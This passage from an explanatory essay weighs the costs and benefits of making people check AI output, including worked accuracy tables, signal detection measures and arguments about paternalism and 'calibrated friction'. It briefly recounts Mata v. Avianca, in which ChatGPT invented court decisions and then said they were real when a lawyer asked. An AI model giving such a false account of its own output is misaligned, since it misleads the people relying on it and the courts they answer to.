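| 90% | 4.0 | 0.90 | +3.10 points | $3.10 | $2.10 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 0.95 | +1.05 points | $1.05 | $0.05 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.99 | −0.59 points | −$0.59 | −$1.59 |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, the step earns five cents a claim, or $2 for a queue of forty. At 99%, the handler sees 99 right answers for every wrong one, so wrongly changing even a small share of the right ones outweighs the errors fixed. With these rates, checking lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 97.6% of the time (0.40 / 0.41), even if the handler's time were free.

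The result depends heavily on the two rates, which vary between tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's answers to questions on which it had low confidence adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. By contrast, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court rulings against defendants who had not responded caught most of the AI's mistakes. In the 2021 nutrition experiment, the gains and losses nearly canceled out, so overall performance was about equal.

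Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a related threshold by treating a check as a search for an error that may not exist. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and sorting out a missed one later takes 600. Checking then saves time on average only if the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. By his formula, the best checking time is about nine minutes for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and under one minute for an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, so no fixed-length step would suit both. Lijo assumes that checkers never change a right answer to a wrong one, so his threshold is probably too low for people who sometimes do.

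### The case for refusing

As AI systems become more accurate, more tasks move toward the bottom row of the table. The fix rate may also fall, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). If the handler fixed only 20% of errors at 99% accuracy, checking would lower accuracy by 0.79 points instead of 0.59.

An employee can also reasonably refuse an effortful design even when checking would benefit the company. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that in code review, a quick skim becomes rational if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

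As the AI improves, a bonus for accuracy becomes a poor way to keep people checking its work. If the handler fixes 40% of the AI's errors and never makes a correct decision wrong, checking a 95% accurate AI adds two correct decisions per 100. A bonus paid for each correct decision would have to be $50 to cover $1 of effort per check. It would have to be $250 at 99% accuracy and $2,500 at 99.9%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves.

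The experiments in favor of forcing functions may also have little bearing on people who already pay attention. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, explained her doubts in a 2022 post on a statistics blog. Her first reaction to such results is disappointment that interrupting people was enough. If a pause improves decisions, people probably weren't deciding deliberately to begin with. She thinks the harder cases are those in which people do reason, but from misleading beliefs. She also worries that the appeal of a small nudge with a big effect hides the different reasons people are careless.

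The fix rate in the calculation should count only errors that a person would have missed without the step. A handler who already reads every file gains almost nothing from a step designed to prompt those who don't, but still spends two minutes on it.

Hullman acknowledges that misinformation and overreliance are important problems, and that asking people to stop and think may help more than most alternatives. She would also rather researchers credit the interruption for any benefit than credit a sophisticated explanation that came with it. A comment under the post, apparently hers, suggests using a forcing function as a baseline to estimate how much attention alone improves decisions.

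In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) question whether experiments on AI-assisted decisions prove that people decide badly without help. All 39 of the studies they reviewed, from 2018 to 2021, drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one version, to work out the best decision. A participant who follows a wrong suggestion may have made the best choice given what they knew, like someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast says rain and then has a dry day. Hullman and colleagues accept that such experiments can still show that a design raised accuracy, but the experiments can't show that people who did without the design were irrational.

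Effortful designs can also be criticized as paternalistic, meaning that they interfere with people's choices for their own good. Someone planning a weekend trip may know that the chatbot makes mistakes and still prefer an occasional bad restaurant to a series of questions, which is a decision about their own time and dinner. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) goes further by appealing to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking. It argues that an institution that restricts the tools people have come to think with owes them a justification and a way to consent or object. A deliberate delay would fail this standard if the screen presented it as technical processing, as the wait design in the 2021 experiment did.

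### The case against refusing

Accuracy counts every mistake alike, so it can miss a benefit. Suppose two reviewers each examine 100 fraudulent and 100 honest claims:

| | Frauds caught | Honest customers accused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 80 | 20 | 160 of 200 |
| Second reviewer | 90 | 30 | 160 of 200 |

The two reviewers are equally accurate, but the second accuses ten more innocent people because that reviewer needs less evidence to call a claim fraudulent. Signal detection theory measures this with the criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. H is the share of real frauds caught, F is the share of honest customers accused, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower criterion means the reviewer needs less evidence. The first reviewer's criterion is 0 and the second's is −0.38.

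*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* applied this measure to 290 people who judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but with each of the three designs that recommended an answer, people needed less evidence than people without AI. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The design that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on the criterion. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent the shift.

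The design without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. At $30 an hour, the difference costs about 16 cents, so the slower design would pay for itself if it prevented one false accusation costing $200 in every thousand decisions. However, the shift in people's criterion caused by the recommendations may not have done any harm. People without AI were already very cautious, with a baseline criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. That would be alarming in a criminal investigation but might be welcome in a first screening for a treatable disease.

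The same point changes the calculation for a 99% accurate AI. If an AI error costs more than $300 and wrongly overturning a right answer costs only $20, the handler's check is worth the $1 it costs even though it lowers accuracy.

Checking may also preserve a skill. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered an AI's recommendations. Su and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which writers who thought of ideas before getting AI help had more original ideas and felt more confident in their creativity. The benefit to the person could be large over a career. If, hypothetically, a year of accepting suggestions cut the handler's fix rate from 40% to 20%, the gain from checking a 95% accurate AI would fall from 1.05 points to 0.05, and the handler's checks would be of little use.

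The paternalism charge is much weaker when the errors harm someone else. Suppose a wrongly refused storm claim costs a family $8,000. At 95% accuracy, the handler's check is then worth $84 a claim. The handler may have almost no stake in the outcome, so refusing the step saves them two minutes at the family's expense. In another example, Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft. One spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, and the other accepts the draft in six minutes. The second analyst saves 28 minutes but leaves the wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

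High stakes don't justify every check, though. With a 99% accurate AI, the same check costs the family an average of $47 a claim, because it spoils more answers than it fixes. But if the handler could overturn the AI only after finding a specific fault in the file, and this cut the share of spoiled answers from 1% to 0.2%, the check would be worth about $16 a claim.

Some people have to check AI output because they are responsible for the result. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. The court sanctioned the lawyers and their firm. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), lawyers have a duty to review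 AI output before relying on it and to verify it in proportion to the task and the tool. They don't fulfil that duty just by using a tool that is accurate on average.

The duty is to check, however, not to use a particular interface. A lawyer who looks up every citation has met that duty and can reasonably refuse a chatbot that requires users to give their own answer first. Giuseppe Riva, the psychologist who thinks consumers abandon demanding systems, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in healthcare and law may be more willing to accept friction.

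Perhaps the strongest reply is that people who refuse may have misjudged what they would gain, as learners often do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answers. Using unverified answers gives them a noisier and more optimistic impression. A handler who never checks may therefore believe that a 95% accurate AI is 99% accurate. The handler would then calculate that checking loses $1.59 a claim, when it really gains five cents or, for the family with the storm damage, $84.

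Lijo calculates how much time such a mistake loses in his example. Suppose the AI errs on 10% of tasks and a worker believes that it errs on 1%. The worker saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but loses about 33 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the errors. Underrating the AI by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. He tested part of this by having AI reviewers check financial figures drafted by another AI. When he told them to expect a tenth of the true error rate instead of the true rate, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The test doesn't show that people would behave the same way.

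A worker can reasonably turn down an effortful design because the AI is accurate enough only if they know that it is. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. A compulsory step could therefore be reasonable at first but become unreasonable once a company has built up that record.

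### Friction in proportion to risk

Both cases suggest adding a step only where it is likely to help. Karnatak and colleagues call this "calibrated friction", meaning that an interface requires more effort when relying on a particular output is riskier. A well-supported answer in a low-stakes task would appear with no extra step. If the sources conflict or the consequences are serious, the interface might ask the user to open a cited source or confirm an action.

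Return to the 95% accurate AI and $100 errors, and suppose a warning signal flags 20 of every 100 claims, which contain four of the five errors:

| Claims | AI errors | Value of the step per claim | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flagged | 4 | $6.20 | $124 |
| 80 not flagged | 1 | −$1.49 | −$119 |
| All 100 | 5 | $0.05 | $5 |

The five-cent gain from checking every claim combines a large gain on a few claims with a large loss on the rest. A handler who resents having to check the unflagged claims is right about those. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research with a similar pattern, in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and felt needlessly burdened when there was too much.

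To justify a proportionate design, its makers would first have to show that the signal finds errors, because flagging 20 claims at random would be worth only $1 in total. Karnatak and colleagues advise against using the AI's own statements of confidence, which tend to be high whether or not the AI is right. They prefer signals such as how well the retrieved sources match the question and whether those sources agree. They also warn that slowing down users who are already focused on a misleading cue, such as an unreliable confidence score, only makes them study it longer.

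The makers would also have to show that the step corrects more errors than it causes on the flagged cases. Karnatak and colleagues cite the 2021 experiment as evidence that forcing functions can reduce overreliance without eliminating appropriate reliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also reduced reliance on correct suggestions in that experiment, and the makers would have to count that loss too.

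Finally, users have to understand what the friction means. Karnatak and colleagues describe a research tool, used by more than 2,200 professionals, that declines to answer when its documents don't support a claim. When it contained about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After it grew to over 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users could read a refusal as a warning about the evidence. Rare friction may therefore be more informative as well as less effortful for users. Their framework is a set of principles that they did not test in an experiment.

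### Friction as a defense of independent thought

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that fluent, effortless answers lead people to stop reasoning for themselves, and that over time this weakens society's ability to resist manipulation and oversee AI. To counter this, they propose having several AI agents present structured disagreements, with one playing devil's advocate, and making the user decide between their positions.

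They would require such friction in high-stakes areas such as healthcare, courts and the analysis of disinformation, and prohibit it for simple lookups and for emergencies in which a delay could be fatal. A weekend traveler could still use the quick chatbot under this proposal.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Xu and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,223 research papers and found that the share defending human control over thinking fell from 19.1% in 2025 to 13.1% in early 2026. These figures describe what researchers write about and don't show whether users are losing the ability to reason. The paper contains no experiment with users, and its main claims about friction are hypotheses for others to test. One is that too much disagreement overwhelms people, who then give in to the AI anyway. Another is that novices will rely on the structured disagreements more than experts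 do.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the burden of extra effort could fall hardest on people with cognitive decline or little digital experience, and propose adjusting the difficulty to the user. Kocaballi and colleagues, who tested awkward AI tools on designers, suggest a further limit, that friction should be "a nudge, not a trap". A step that users cannot skip would exceed that limit, so its makers need the stronger justification that skipping it harms other people.

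The hardest claim to justify is that thinking has value even when it changes nothing. Xu and colleagues would count a one-click acceptance as a failure whether or not the AI was right. Suppose a doctor recognizes a suggested dose from hundreds of earlier patients and approves it with one click. By their standard the design has failed, although the doctor used real expertise and the patient received the right dose. To justify making that doctor argue with a devil's advocate, Xu and colleagues would have to show that this makes the doctor better at catching wrong doses, or that patients gain something else they would be willing to wait for.
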